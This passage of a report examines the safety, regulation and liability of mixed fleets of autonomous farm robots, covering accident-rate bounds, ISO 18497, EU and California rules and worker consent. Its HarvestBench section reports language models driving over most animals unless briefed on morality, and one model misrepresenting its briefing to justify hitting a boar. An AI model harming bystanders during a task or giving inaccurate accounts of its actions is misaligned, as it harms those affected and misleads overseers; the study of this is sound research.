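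e^(−λT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

For 1,300 hours, the upper bound is 3/1,300, or about one accident per 433 hours. A tractor working 40 hours a week would reach 433 hours in about 11 weeks. The true accident rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule out a rate that high.

Even this bound applies only to conditions like those in the trial. Cal/OSHA staff who visited in February 2022 found that workers had been moved out of the field where the tractor was being tested, although the trial was supposed to examine how well it avoided them (Berg, 2022, *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*). The trial was also limited to two sites in northern California, and its first 500 hours came before Cal/OSHA allowed remote operation.

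Monarch's chief of staff told the board that the trial could not produce meaningful safety data because Cal/OSHA had barred workers from coming within 16 feet (4.9 m) of the tractor. The trial also covered spraying and weeding, when no worker would normally be nearby. The accident-free hours cannot show how safe the tractor is around pickers.

Monarch also reported 40,498 detections of people in 590 hours, with no injuries. That is more than one detection a minute, so the tractor was sometimes near people. But one person can be detected many times, and the total leaves out anyone the tractor failed to detect. Berg concluded that the dataset was too small to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a driver.

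Larger records give tighter bounds. The table applies the same calculation to other figures that the industry gave California.

| Record | What the industry reported | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch tractors | 1,300 hours without an accident | One per 433 hours |
| Blue White Robotics machines | 10,000 hours of safe operation | One per 3,333 hours |
| More than 500 autonomous farm machines | 350,000 "safe use hours" | One per 117,000 hours |
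| More than 900 driverless mining trucks | 90 million miles without a system-related lost-time injury | One per 30 million miles |

The rows measure different things, and "safe" may not always mean that nothing happened. The farm figures combine machines that work in different ways and places. Board members disagreed about how far such data applied to California. One wanted to use results from other states. The board's executive officer agreed with union representatives that Midwestern row crops were too different. Another member expected many incidents to go unreported.

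The mining trucks have by far the longest record. Their makers, Caterpillar and Komatsu, have run them since 1994. However, the figure covers only injuries the industry classed as "system-related". If two trucks each worked as designed but together caused an accident, someone would have to decide whether it counted as system-related. Mines also control entry far more strictly than most farms do.

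### Counting meetings as well as hours

Operating hours are a poor measure of how safely robots interact, because a tractor can work 1,300 hours without meeting another robot. For A and B, the number of times they meet at the gap is a more useful measure.

If two robots meet four times an hour and work ten hours a day, they meet 40 times a day. To show with 95% confidence that they collide less than once in 100,000 meetings, they would need about 300,000 meetings without a collision, which would take one pair 7,500 working days. If 75 farms each ran an identical pair in similar fields, they could collect the same evidence in 100 days.

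Software updates make this harder. If each maker updates its robot every two weeks and the two alternate, the joint policy changes every week. At 40 meetings a day, A and B meet 280 times in a seven-day week. Even with no collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate for that version of the software is 3/280, or about one collision in 93 meetings, which is just over two days' work. Earlier results remain useful if an update doesn't affect how the robots meet, but someone has to check that first.

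Near misses should be more common than collisions, so they can provide evidence sooner. John Shutske, a farm safety researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was among the experts who called for machines to record near misses automatically, according to Agri-Pulse. The fleet controller could log every emergency stop, every deadlock and every time A and B came closer than their separation distance. The farmer would learn more from five close passes in a week than from another week without a collision.

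However, the log's limits must suit the field conditions. If the fleet controller still uses the dry-soil separation distance after rain, it won't record a near miss when A and B come within 4 m of each other head-on, even though that is too close on wet soil.

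## What do standards and laws require of field robots that work together?

The main rules for field robots apply to one machine at a time. They cover how a robot detects obstacles, stays inside its zone and responds to its supervisor, but include little about how two robots should share a gap. In Europe and Australia, employers whose staff work in the field are largely responsible for assessing the whole fleet, but these employers often lack the technical details they need.

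### The farm machinery standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current version of ISO 18497, its safety standard for autonomous farm machinery, in July 2024. This version has four parts and replaced a single document from 2018.

| Part | Subject | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine design | Starting up, operating modes, lights, alarms, monitoring and faults |
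| 2 | Obstacle protection | Systems that protect people and objects in the machine's path |
| 3 | Operating zones | Systems that keep the machine from leaving its zone by accident |
| 4 | Verification | Ways to check that a machine follows the other parts |

Standards of this kind are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 18497, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), is deliberately general. It sets out design principles for the significant hazards of a machine's intended use and of any misuse the maker can reasonably foresee. It leaves the details to standards for particular kinds of machine, which take precedence where they exist. Where there are none, the maker relies on its own risk assessment, so two makers can both follow ISO 18497 and still choose different minimum distances, like the makers whose filters made robot A back away while B followed.

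The standard is mainly meant to protect operators and bystanders from injury, so a deadlock that only causes delay is not a central concern. It does not cover public roads, so robots that cross a public lane between two fields need to meet other rules there.

Part 4's four annexes cover the physical properties of people and objects, environmental influences such as weather, test objects, and examples of test procedures. ISO labels all four "informative", which means makers do not have to follow them.

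### Why the levels for cars do not fit

Car makers describe automation with six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself everywhere). ISO rejected this system for farm machinery because a farm machine often does several jobs at once, each with its own degree of automation. A tractor might steer itself while a person sets the height of the tool behind it.

ISO 18497 instead describes combinations of functions. In a "partially automated" combination, a person stays in control throughout, although the machine may hold the tool at a set height. In a "semi-autonomous" one, the machine works by itself for part of the job and under manual control for the rest. ISO stresses that these terms are not levels or categories of machine. The same combination can carry different risks on different machines, so ISO concluded that it could not base precise safety requirements on these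 terms alone. A farmer could not work out from a level number how much distance robot A needs to stop on wet soil, or whether A or B goes first.

### Two robots in one zone

Part 3 comes closest to addressing a shared field, but ISO limits it to keeping a machine inside its operating zone. It does not cover the zone itself, including its location and type of boundary. The draft, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2022), had headings for boundary detection, operational limits, monitoring and faults. Two robots that share a zone can both meet these requirements and still collide inside it.

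A farmer could give each robot its own zone. If both always stop before the boundary, they cannot collide with each other, even if the radio fails. But both need the gap in the headland, so the fleet controller would have to reassign the gap from A's zone to B's after A has left. Part 3 does not cover this handover because it is part of zone design.

None of the headings in Part 1, Part 4 or the draft of Part 3 mentions coordination between machines. Piovaccari and colleagues explain that a machine designed to these principles should go into a safe state when it detects an obstacle in its hazard zone, so if A and B treat each other as obstacles, they will deadlock at the gap.

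The mining standard ISO 17757 (2019), *Earth-moving machinery and mining*, has a wider scope. It covers autonomous machines and the systems they depend on, such as communications, positioning and the software people use to supervise them. On a farm, a similar standard would set safety requirements for the fleet controller as well as for A and B. It would be harder to apply, though, because a mine often buys its trucks and traffic software as one system, while a farmer may add a hired robot from another maker for a fortnight.

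### What EU law will require from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements that makers must meet before they sell a machine in the EU. It replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Some older publications give the date as 14 January.

The 2023 Machinery Regulation is the first EU law to define autonomous mobile machinery, which it describes as mobile machines that can ensure all their essential safety functions in their travel and working area without an operator's constant involvement. Tractors come under a separate regulation from 2013, which, as Piovaccari and colleagues point out, does not address autonomous vehicles. A driverless tractor and a weeding robot in the same field can therefore come under different laws.

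The new regulation requires an autonomous machine to work in an enclosed area with guards or protective devices, to detect people, animals and other obstacles that could create a risk, or to do both. Detection is the only practical choice in most open fields.

The regulation also introduces a supervisor, a person who monitors the machine while it works by itself. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, explains that the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and that the supervisor can stop and restart it. The supervisor may be elsewhere, but can restart the machine only if they can see its working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to run if the supervisory function is switched off.

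These rules would prevent some of the hurried approvals described earlier. If dust stopped eight robots at once, the supervisor would need a view of each robot's area before restarting that robot. However, the regulation does not limit how many machines one person may supervise, and a view of robot A's area may not show that robot B is about to enter it.

### Software that changes its behaviour

If a machine's behaviour is designed to evolve, the maker's risk assessment must cover changes that are foreseeable when the machine is sold. The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the maker must make it possible to keep that data for a year. New versions of the safety software must be logged for five years.

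The limit on task and movement space would not by itself prevent every harmful change. In the earlier example, robot B caused a deadlock by learning to wait too close to the gap, even though it was still doing its own job inside its own area.

Some learning systems also need certification by an independent body. Piovaccari and colleagues say this applies to machines with machine learning and AI-based safety systems. The regulation's wording is narrower, covering systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* also identifies the treatment of self-evolving systems as decisive.

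This leaves room for argument about a network that the maker trains in advance and keeps fixed during use, like the obstacle-recognition networks on many farm machines. The maker may still replace the network every two weeks. A learned policy that only decides which robot goes first may not need certification either, if a separate written safety filter prevents collisions. So a maker could certify every safety function in a robot without anyone checking how the robot takes turns with others.

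### The EU's AI Act

Until 2026, a robot with AI in its safety system had to meet both the EU's machinery rules and its AI Act. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, and most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

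These requirements cover risk management, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Reports from farms would be especially useful for fleets, because they could reveal problems between robots from different makers that neither maker found in its own tests. EUROGIP notes that the requirements' effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

Industry supported the change. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that avoiding a second assessment saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that AI performs a growing number of safety-critical functions and that its failure can seriously injure or kill workers.

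Moving machinery out of the AI Act could result in less strict requirements, although the omnibus calls for a consistent level of protection. This is a stronger objection to the move than the delay until August 2028, because the omnibus also postponed the Act's own rules for AI in products to that date. Robots sold between January 2027 and August 2028 must still meet the machinery regulation's general safety requirements.

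The omnibus also clarifies that AI used only for convenience or to improve performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that only chooses the shortest route for A would probably not count as one, but a fleet controller that uses AI to let robots into the gap probably would, because an error could send B towards A or the picker.

### California's operator rule

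California, by contrast, has required a driver on farm equipment since 1977, according to Hampton in *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes the central requirement, that self-propelled equipment moving under its own power must "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls".

The operator may leave the normal driving position only if they stay within 10 feet (3 m) of the controls, can see the machine's path and anyone nearby, and are close enough to stop it. The machine may then go no faster than 2 mph (0.89 m/s). Robots A and B would have to slow down by about 40% from their top speed of 1.5 m/s, and in practice each would need its own operator.

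Monarch Tractor asked for an exception to the rule in December 2021, arguing partly that it was ambiguous. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board cited Cal/OSHA's view that the rule was clear and also covered self-driving tractors. The board rejected the request in 2022. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*, several board members objected that Monarch's trial had not involved farmworker unions or labour groups.

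Cal/OSHA softened its position in 2024, explaining in a memo that driverless machines may operate if no workers are in the zone of danger. Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, understands the reasoning to be that a field without employees is not a "place of employment", so Cal/OSHA has no authority there.

In April 2026, Bonterra Organic Estates announced a trial of six Thorvald robots at a vineyard near Hopland, where they treat about 80 hectares of vines with ultraviolet light at night. Godwin considers such night work consistent with the empty-field reading, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed this. A person in the field also controls the robots, and if that person is an employee, it is unclear whether the field counts as empty.

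### Four options and an impasse

In November 2024, the board set up an advisory committee of growers, makers, unions, researchers and regulators. Its staff then presented four options, which Agri-Pulse described:

- allow only light, low-powered and slow autonomous machines in fields with people
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, as California does for driverless cars
- require Cal/OSHA's approval for each machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses
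- make no new rule, and continue to grant exceptions to individual companies

The first option would reduce the harm from a collision. Each Thorvald at Hopland weighs about 410 kg, so an 18-tonne tractor at the same speed has about 44 times as much kinetic energy. But light robots can still deadlock or trap a picker between them. The third option would examine each machine separately, so it could miss two approved machines that are dangerous together. Its near-miss reports would help find such pairs if they identified both machines.

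Growers and manufacturers mostly opposed new restrictions. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called it absurd that similar machines may run without a rider in parks and along roads but not on farms. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers warned that hundreds of permit applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. The investor Connie Bowen said young companies often raise enough money to last 18 months and could fail while they wait for a permit. Farmers also argue that driverless sprayers keep workers away from pesticides.

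Labour representatives want better data and clear safeguards first. Rob Carrion, who represents a union of operating engineers, asked for more information on incidents and near misses. The lack of accident records described earlier supports this request but makes it hard to meet. Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from California workplaces, which "cannot be collected under existing law".

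A company can still collect some data by applying for an experimental exception, as Monarch and the driverless-tractor company Agtonomy have done, but the data comes slowly and from one company at a time. Monarch filed notice in November 2025 that it was laying off 97 workers, so the board can't count on its trial for much more evidence. None of these trials would provide data on mixed fleets unless the board asked for it.

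Joseph Alioto, the board's chair, said the board would not decide soon. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *California's Ag Workforce of the Future* reported that Alioto had quickly dismissed the staff's recommendations. The Mendocino Voice found no item on autonomous equipment on any board agenda from January to August 2026, and no formal proposal for a new rule. Nothing appears to have changed since, so the operator rule still applied in late 2026.

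### Where the supervisor has to be

Japan's approach falls between California's operator rule and the EU's remote supervision. Its national test methods for autonomous tractors and rice transplanters assume that nobody is on board but an operator supervises from in or near the field, according to Piovaccari and colleagues.

| Rules | Where the person has to be | Consequence for A and B |
|---|---|---|
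| California's operator rule | On the machine, or within 3 m of its controls at low speed | In practice, one operator for each robot |
| Japan's test methods | In or near the field | One person could watch both from the headland |
| EU machinery regulation | Anywhere, with a direct or indirect view before restarting a machine | One person could supervise both from an office |

A supervisor in the headland can see and speak to a picker whom no camera covers. On a large field, though, the far end may be hundreds of metres away, where a good camera would give a better view. None of these arrangements determines how the supervisor's commands to robot A should affect robot B.

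Codes of practice can help because they are written for the people who use the machines as well as those who design them. In 2023 the British Standards Institution published BS 8646, a code of practice on using autonomous machines in farming and horticulture. Australian grain growers and the machinery industry have also produced a code for field machines with autonomous functions. These codes are not laws, but an inspector or court may compare a farmer's precautions with them.

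### Who has to assess a mixed fleet?

Suppose a farmer owns robot A, a contractor brings robot B, and a labour agency employs the picker. Each robot's maker has to assess its own machine, including foreseeable misuse. The maker of A can foresee that A will meet other vehicles, but it can't test A with every robot a contractor might bring, or with software that another maker hasn't released yet.

A company that sells A, B and the fleet controller as one product has a wider duty. EU law treats a group of machines as a single machine if someone arranges and controls them to work as an integral whole for a common purpose. The company that puts the group together then counts as its manufacturer and has to assess it as a whole. This rule probably covers robots that can work only under one fleet controller. It is less clear whether it covers A and B if they work independently and only exchange positions.

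A farmer who connects the two robots could also take on a manufacturer's duties. Under the machinery regulation, this can happen when someone substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, in a way its maker did not plan, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. For example, a farmer might install software that overrides A's rules for entering the gap. Running A and B in the same field would probably not count as a substantial modification.

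If nobody has assembled the fleet as a product, workplace law covers much of what product law does not. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to assess the risks to their workers and, where several businesses share a workplace, to cooperate and coordinate their precautions. Britain's Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 impose similar duties. Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act requires everyone who shares a safety duty to consult and coordinate with the others, as far as is reasonably practicable.

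In the example, the farmer, the contractor and the agency all have duties, and none can rely on the makers' separate certificates. They need to agree on who controls the gap, who can stop both robots, and how the picker will know when it is safe to cross. They also need to know each robot's stopping distance on wet soil and which point on the machine its reported position refers to.

The makers have this information, but their manuals may not include it, because the duty to provide safety information mainly covers each machine's own risks. A farmer can ask for it before buying or hiring a robot and make it a condition of the contract. If a maker will not provide the details, it is safer to run A and B in the field only at different times.

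The employers also have to review their assessment when something important changes, such as a robot's software, but they will know about an update only if the maker tells them.

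## Who bears the risks, and who is responsible?

Growers and robot makers stand to earn most of the money from autonomous fleets, while people who work or walk near the machines face much of the new danger. The robots also remove some old dangers, mainly for people who drive tractors or spray pesticides. When the combined actions of several robots injure someone, even though each robot worked as designed, the makers, the fleet software supplier, the grower and the supervisor may each have been able to prevent it. Unless they agree in advance who is responsible for the whole fleet, the injured person may have to make claims against all of them.

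### Who gains and who is exposed

Robots improve safety most clearly in jobs where the driver is the only person present. In *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, Kernazitskas (2022) assessed Monarch Tractor's request to change California's operator rule. Taking the worker off the machine during mowing or spraying ends their exposure to noise, heat and chemicals, and safety engineers regard ending exposure as the most effective kind of protection.

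It is uncertain how many lives driverless tractors could save. Monarch told the state that tractor accidents cause about a third of farm deaths. A manager at another tractor company, Sabanto, said most farm deaths happen on or around tractors, and Agri-Pulse gave the overall rate as 26 deaths per 100,000 agricultural workers. If Monarch's figure is right, driverless tractors could prevent at most about nine of those 26 deaths, even if they never hurt anyone.

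Some robots replace one hazard with another. Coryell (2026), in *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?*, reports that the ultraviolet robots described earlier let organic growers spray less, but people have to stay away from the lamps.

Workers who remain in the field face other dangers. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation, which represents farmworkers, warned that dust and mud can cover a robot's sensors and that branches can damage them. Eric Berg, a deputy chief at Cal/OSHA, expected robots to "control the pace of work" and cause more heat illness and strain injuries, as Agri-Pulse reported.

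Suppose a picker fills a tray in ten minutes and then takes two minutes to carry it away. In an hour, they fill five trays and spend ten minutes walking upright. If a robot carries the trays, the picker can fill six, but spends the whole hour picking. A picker paid by the tray earns 20% more, unless the grower lowers the rate, while one paid by the hour works harder for the same money.

Sparrow and Howard (2020), in *Robots in Agriculture*, expect robots to shift power from workers to employers. One person can supervise several machines, so there are fewer jobs, and those that remain may need less skill. The robots' sensors can also monitor the staff. Sparrow and Howard accept that much farm work is exhausting and dangerous, and that robots could make it worthwhile to grow crops that now cost too much to pick. They made these predictions before most of today's fleets existed, and they call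 for research to measure the effects.

Neighbours could benefit if robots spray more precisely. But Sparrow and Howard point out that cheaper spraying could lead farmers to spray more, or to use stronger pesticides once no worker is nearby. Walkers gain little from the robots and have no training in how to behave around them.

Market pressure may not correct this imbalance. *Managing the risks of artificial intelligence in agriculture* (Sparrow, Howard and Degeling, 2021) argues that companies have stronger incentives to pursue the benefits of AI than to avoid its risks, because avoiding them may require acting in the common interest. For example, pickers bear part of the extra danger when a grower buys a faster fleet to increase output.

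### Consent and voice

Few pickers can freely choose whether to work beside robots. This lack of choice prompted the complaint that Monarch's California trial had involved no worker representatives. The state safety board rejected the company's petition by four votes to three, according to Precision Farming Dealer.

David Thomas, the board's chair at the time, told the hearing that workers who can lose their jobs "at the whim of the employer" will not speak up. Another member, David Harrison, criticised Monarch for choosing two farms without labour representation, Agri-Pulse reported. Monarch reported no close calls in the trial, but workers who feared for their jobs may not have reported any that occurred.

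Monarch's chief of staff, Jake Winters, later said the company had approached unions about the trial and that they had replied that they did not foresee a tractor without a driver on board. If so, the unions may have seen little point in helping to test one.

Farm groups answer that delay also harms workers. Peter Ansel of the California Farm Bureau said the current approach leaves workers "asked to remain in hazardous tasks", according to Agri-Pulse. Robert Moutrie of the California Chamber of Commerce feared that a cautious start could postpone real use by another decade. At the 2017 to 2022 rate, tractors would kill about 23 people in California over that decade. Driverless machines could prevent only some of those deaths, and only on farms that bought them.

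The argument about delay is convincing for spraying an empty orchard, where a robot takes someone out of danger, but much weaker for harvesting, where pickers stay in the field and the robots add a hazard. Nola Kennedy, a board member and professor of industrial hygiene, suggested starting with pesticide sprayers and other machines that work when no workers are present. Growers' groups objected that this would produce no data from ordinary workplaces.

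Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards proxy data in autonomous agriculture* reported that the current rule limits the trials that would provide data for changing it. But Harrison worried that employers would put workers at risk just to collect that data. A trial could address both concerns if it began with robots in empty fields and added workers later, with the workers' representatives able to stop the trial.

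Farmworkers have had little say. At one long hearing, the only speaker with farmworker experience was Hernan Hernandez, who directs the California Farmworker Foundation. He said workers care about safety, but many also want the chance to earn higher wages. The grower Larry Jacobs said his staff love the equipment. That may be true, but an employer's account is no substitute for asking the staff in private.

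In *Responsible development of autonomous robotics in agriculture*, Rose, Lyon and colleagues (2021) found that developers mostly consult farmers and workers about whether a robot is easy to use, and seldom ask whether they want it. One study the paper cites did ask fruit pickers how robots might affect their job security. Rose and colleagues recommend trained facilitators, because managers have more power than workers and many migrant workers speak another language.

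California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board offered interpreting into Spanish and Mixteco, an Indigenous language of Mexico, for its *Autonomous/Driverless Ag Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Interpreting lets more workers follow the discussion, but it doesn't protect them from losing their jobs if they object. To consent freely, a picker needs to know how the robots behave and be able to refuse to work near them without losing pay.

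### When no machine has failed

Suppose the picker is standing in the headland gap, with posts on either side. Robot A arrives from one direction and robot B from the other, and both stop. The picker is trapped, because each maker has programmed its robot to wait until the person leaves rather than reverse and risk hitting someone behind it.

After ten minutes in the sun, the picker climbs over the bar between A and the cart it tows. A's forward-facing scanner now shows a clear path, so A moves off and crushes the picker's leg. Both robots have met their own specifications, but four parties could have prevented the injury.

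| Party | What it could have done | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of A and B | Given the robots a safe way to release a trapped person | Neither had tested its robot with the other one |
| Supplier of the fleet controller | Kept B away while A was waiting for a person | A did not report why it had stopped |
| Grower | Given the pickers a separate path | The manuals did not describe this situation |
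| Supervisor | Stopped both robots and moved B away | Six other robots had raised alarms |

Responsibility for an accident depends on who could have prevented it, what each party knew and controlled, and who profited from taking the risk.

Ryan, van der Burg and Bogaardt (2021), in *Identifying key ethical debates for autonomous robots in agri-food*, describe a view that engineers are responsible for what their robots do and should include users' values in the design. If the makers had asked a picker for advice, the picker might well have wondered how to get out from between two machines. The makers can fairly say that they did not know each other's software. But it is easy to foresee that a person could be caught between a robot and some other obstacle, and robot A was the one that started moving with someone on its tow bar.

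The supplier of the fleet controller bears more responsibility if its software allowed both robots to approach. Only the supplier had information about both machines, and it could have required robot A to report why it had stopped. If the robots coordinated without a central program, there is no such supplier, and whoever put them in the same field bears more of the responsibility.

In this example, the grower chose the robots and the layout and earns money from the work, which is a good reason for the grower to compensate the picker even without being at fault. But Sparrow and Howard note that contracts with technology suppliers already restrict how farmers use their equipment, and that robots may contain even more proprietary software. A grower who cannot inspect or change the rule that made A move should not bear all the blame for that movement.

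Blaming the supervisor for an unanswered alarm is fair only if they had enough information, time and authority to act. The supervisor is the easiest person to blame, because the records will show that nobody answered. But if eight robots need attention at once, the person who set the staffing level made the more important decision.

Some philosophers suggest that sufficiently autonomous robots could be moral agents. Ryan and colleagues discuss this idea, including a "Moral Turing Test", in which people try to tell a machine's moral reasoning from a human's. They conclude that farm robots probably need less ability to make moral decisions than robots that deal directly with people. A carrier robot working among pickers does deal with people, but its designers can still make the important decisions in advance, such as having it always stop for a person. Holding A responsible would also not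 help the picker, since A cannot pay compensation or correct its own design.

### Logs and a named integrator

Logs can help establish what happened. For the accident at the gap, investigators would need each robot's position, sensor readings, messages and software version, along with any commands from the supervisor. The clocks also have to agree, because if they differ by half a second, the logged position of a robot at full speed can be wrong by 0.75 m, and investigators may be unable to tell which robot reached the gap first.

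Who can access the logs matters as much as what they contain. If each maker keeps its own log, the injured picker has to request it from the companies they may want to sue. Sparrow and Howard suggest that farmers should keep and control the data their robots produce, but a farmer can also have reasons to withhold it. It would be safer for an independent investigator to keep the logs. The logs should not be used to monitor how fast people work, so the farm could delete images of workers after a short time unless there has been an incident.

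Even a complete log would not settle who should have prevented the accident. The grower, the contractor and the suppliers could settle part of this before the season by naming an integrator, one company or person responsible for how the machines work together. The integrator would approve new robots and software updates, test them at the gap, and have the power to stop the whole fleet. It would also compensate an injured person, then recover the money from the others.

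This would mostly close the gap for the picker, who would have one party to turn to. The makers would still have to provide details of their robots' behaviour, because the arrangement would not create knowledge that nobody has. The integrator also needs insurance, because otherwise large companies could pass the role to a small contractor who cannot pay.

Suppliers may also go out of business or be sold. Caterpillar bought Monarch after layoffs there, according to Transport Topics' *Caterpillar Buys Autonomous Electric Tractor Firm Monarch*. Whether a buyer takes on responsibility for machines already sold depends on the law and the terms of the sale. An injured worker should not have to depend on those terms, which is another reason to require insurance. Rose and colleagues also call for clearer rules on liability.

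### Animals and the HarvestBench game

If a driverless machine hits an animal, the animal cannot report it and there may be nobody there to notice. Sparrow and Howard warn that organisations may tolerate more harm to animals when fewer people witness it. There is little evidence on how often field robots injure animals. A recent experiment instead tested whether language models would avoid animals in a game.

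*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, each driving a crew of two tractors on a grid of 24 by 16 squares. The tractors had to bring corn to a barn through a pasture containing nine farm animals, nine wild animals, rocks and hay bales. The models made a total of 7,201 decisions.

An autopilot drove the tractors and, by design, chose routes with obstacles. At each obstacle, it stopped and prompted the model for a decision. Driving over an animal or a hay bale had no penalty. Swerving usually used 2 units of fuel from a tank of around 200, and leaving the pasture used more. Hitting a rock used 10 units and damaged the tractor.

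The researchers had each model drive 30 shifts with each of two briefings. In one, they told the models that their team's score depended on the harvest, teamwork and morality, without defining what was moral. In the other, they left morality out. They didn't mention animals in either briefing.

| Model | Animals driven over, morality in briefing | Animals driven over, morality left out | Own crops harvested per shift, out of 6, morality in briefing |
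|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% | 4.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | Not comparable | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% | 4.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 5.3 |

The percentages are shares of encounters. A spared animal can block the road again, so models that spared more animals had more encounters, but counting each animal once changed no result by more than 5.5 percentage points. All the models avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they could use the controls and account for the consequences of damage. The model that ran over the smallest share of animals also brought in the most of its own corn, so sparing animals did not require a poor harvest.

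The briefing had a very large effect on most models. When it left out morality, every model with a comparable result drove over at least 84% of the animals it met. Switching off reasoning, the text a model generates before it answers, also raised the rate under the moral briefing, from 4.5% to 94.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 5.4% to 60.9% for GPT-5 mini.

Even text about driving changed the results. The original briefing contained four points on the tractor's controls, left over from an earlier version of the game. When Brazilek and colleagues removed them, Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from about 18% to 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 39% to 4%. Adding unrelated text of the same length did not bring Gemini's rate back up, so the drop was not caused by the shorter briefing. None of the four points explained the change on its own.

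Some models drove over animals more often when a detour used more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of driving over animals rose from 17% to 38.7% when the fuel needed for a detour increased from 1 unit to 8. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% of animals when detours used the most fuel. Some models drove over animals even when going around them used no extra fuel.

All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models treated farm animals as valuable property. They also acknowledge that the models may have treated some of the wild animals as pests.

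The moral briefing did not significantly change how much corn the models took from a neighbour's field, possibly because the game never presented this as a separate decision. When the researchers explicitly told two of the models that animals counted towards the score, both drove over fewer than 1% of them.

The models could write a short message to the other driver with each decision, and they did so in 89% of their encounters with animals. But most of these messages never reached the other driver, and the researchers did not compare games with and without messages, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether communication makes a crew more careful. It also did not measure collisions between the tractors, and it provides little evidence about mixed fleets because the same model drove both tractors.

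The messages were also a poor record of what happened. The models sent about 600 messages while driving over animals, and none contained the words "kill" or "die". GPT-5.6 Terra justified running over a boar by calling it "safe to pass per briefing", although the briefing only ruled out damage to the tractor. Accident investigators should therefore rely more on recorded sensor data and settings than on a model's explanations.

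### From a grid game to a field

These percentages do not predict how many animals real machines will hit. The commercial fleets described earlier do not use language models to decide whether to drive over something. In the game, the autopilot named every animal correctly and stopped in time, while a real robot has to detect a hare in tall grass and brake on wet soil. Hitting a cow had no penalty in the game, but on a farm it would damage the tractor and the farmer would lose the animal. The pasture in the game also had no people in it.

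The results exclude two models because they often gave no answer. One, Claude Opus 5, failed to respond in 26.5% of encounters, apparently because of a content filter. The game treated an unusable reply as a decision to drive on, but a real machine should stop.

The experiment is more useful as a warning about where to put safety rules. If a farm ever lets a language model direct its machines, a sentence in the model's instructions is weak protection for animals or people, because a change elsewhere in the instructions can make it less effective. A safety filter should enforce the limit, and someone should repeat a fixed set of test encounters after every change to the instructions.

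### Who should set the trade-off?

Every fleet has settings that trade caution against output, such as how fast the robots drive near people and who waits at the gap. At present, an engineer may set these through a reward or default value that nobody on the farm sees. Sparrow and colleagues argue that people should decide democratically how AI is used, and that this matters more as AI becomes more powerful.

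On a farm, the law could set a minimum level of safety, and the grower and the workers' representatives could agree on anything above it. The robots' maker would be responsible for explaining what each setting does. Growers and workers' representatives could make these agreements without waiting for a regulator to approve each machine, which would partly address the industry's complaint about delay.

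To agree on a setting, people need to know how much working time it takes up. If the robots slow from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s over the last 10 m before the gap, each crossing takes about 7 seconds longer. Over 50 crossings, a robot loses less than six minutes, or under 1% of a ten-hour day, while its stopping distance on wet soil falls from 2.85 m to 0.86 m. Most pickers would probably consider this worthwhile, and many growers might too if they saw the figures.

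Pickers also lose time if robots always go first. A picker who waits 15 seconds for them 20 times a day loses five minutes. The fleet controller could record this time along with emergency stops and injured animals, and the grower could share the totals with the staff each week. A sign at the field entrance could show the speed limit, who goes first and how to stop the machines, in the languages the workers read.
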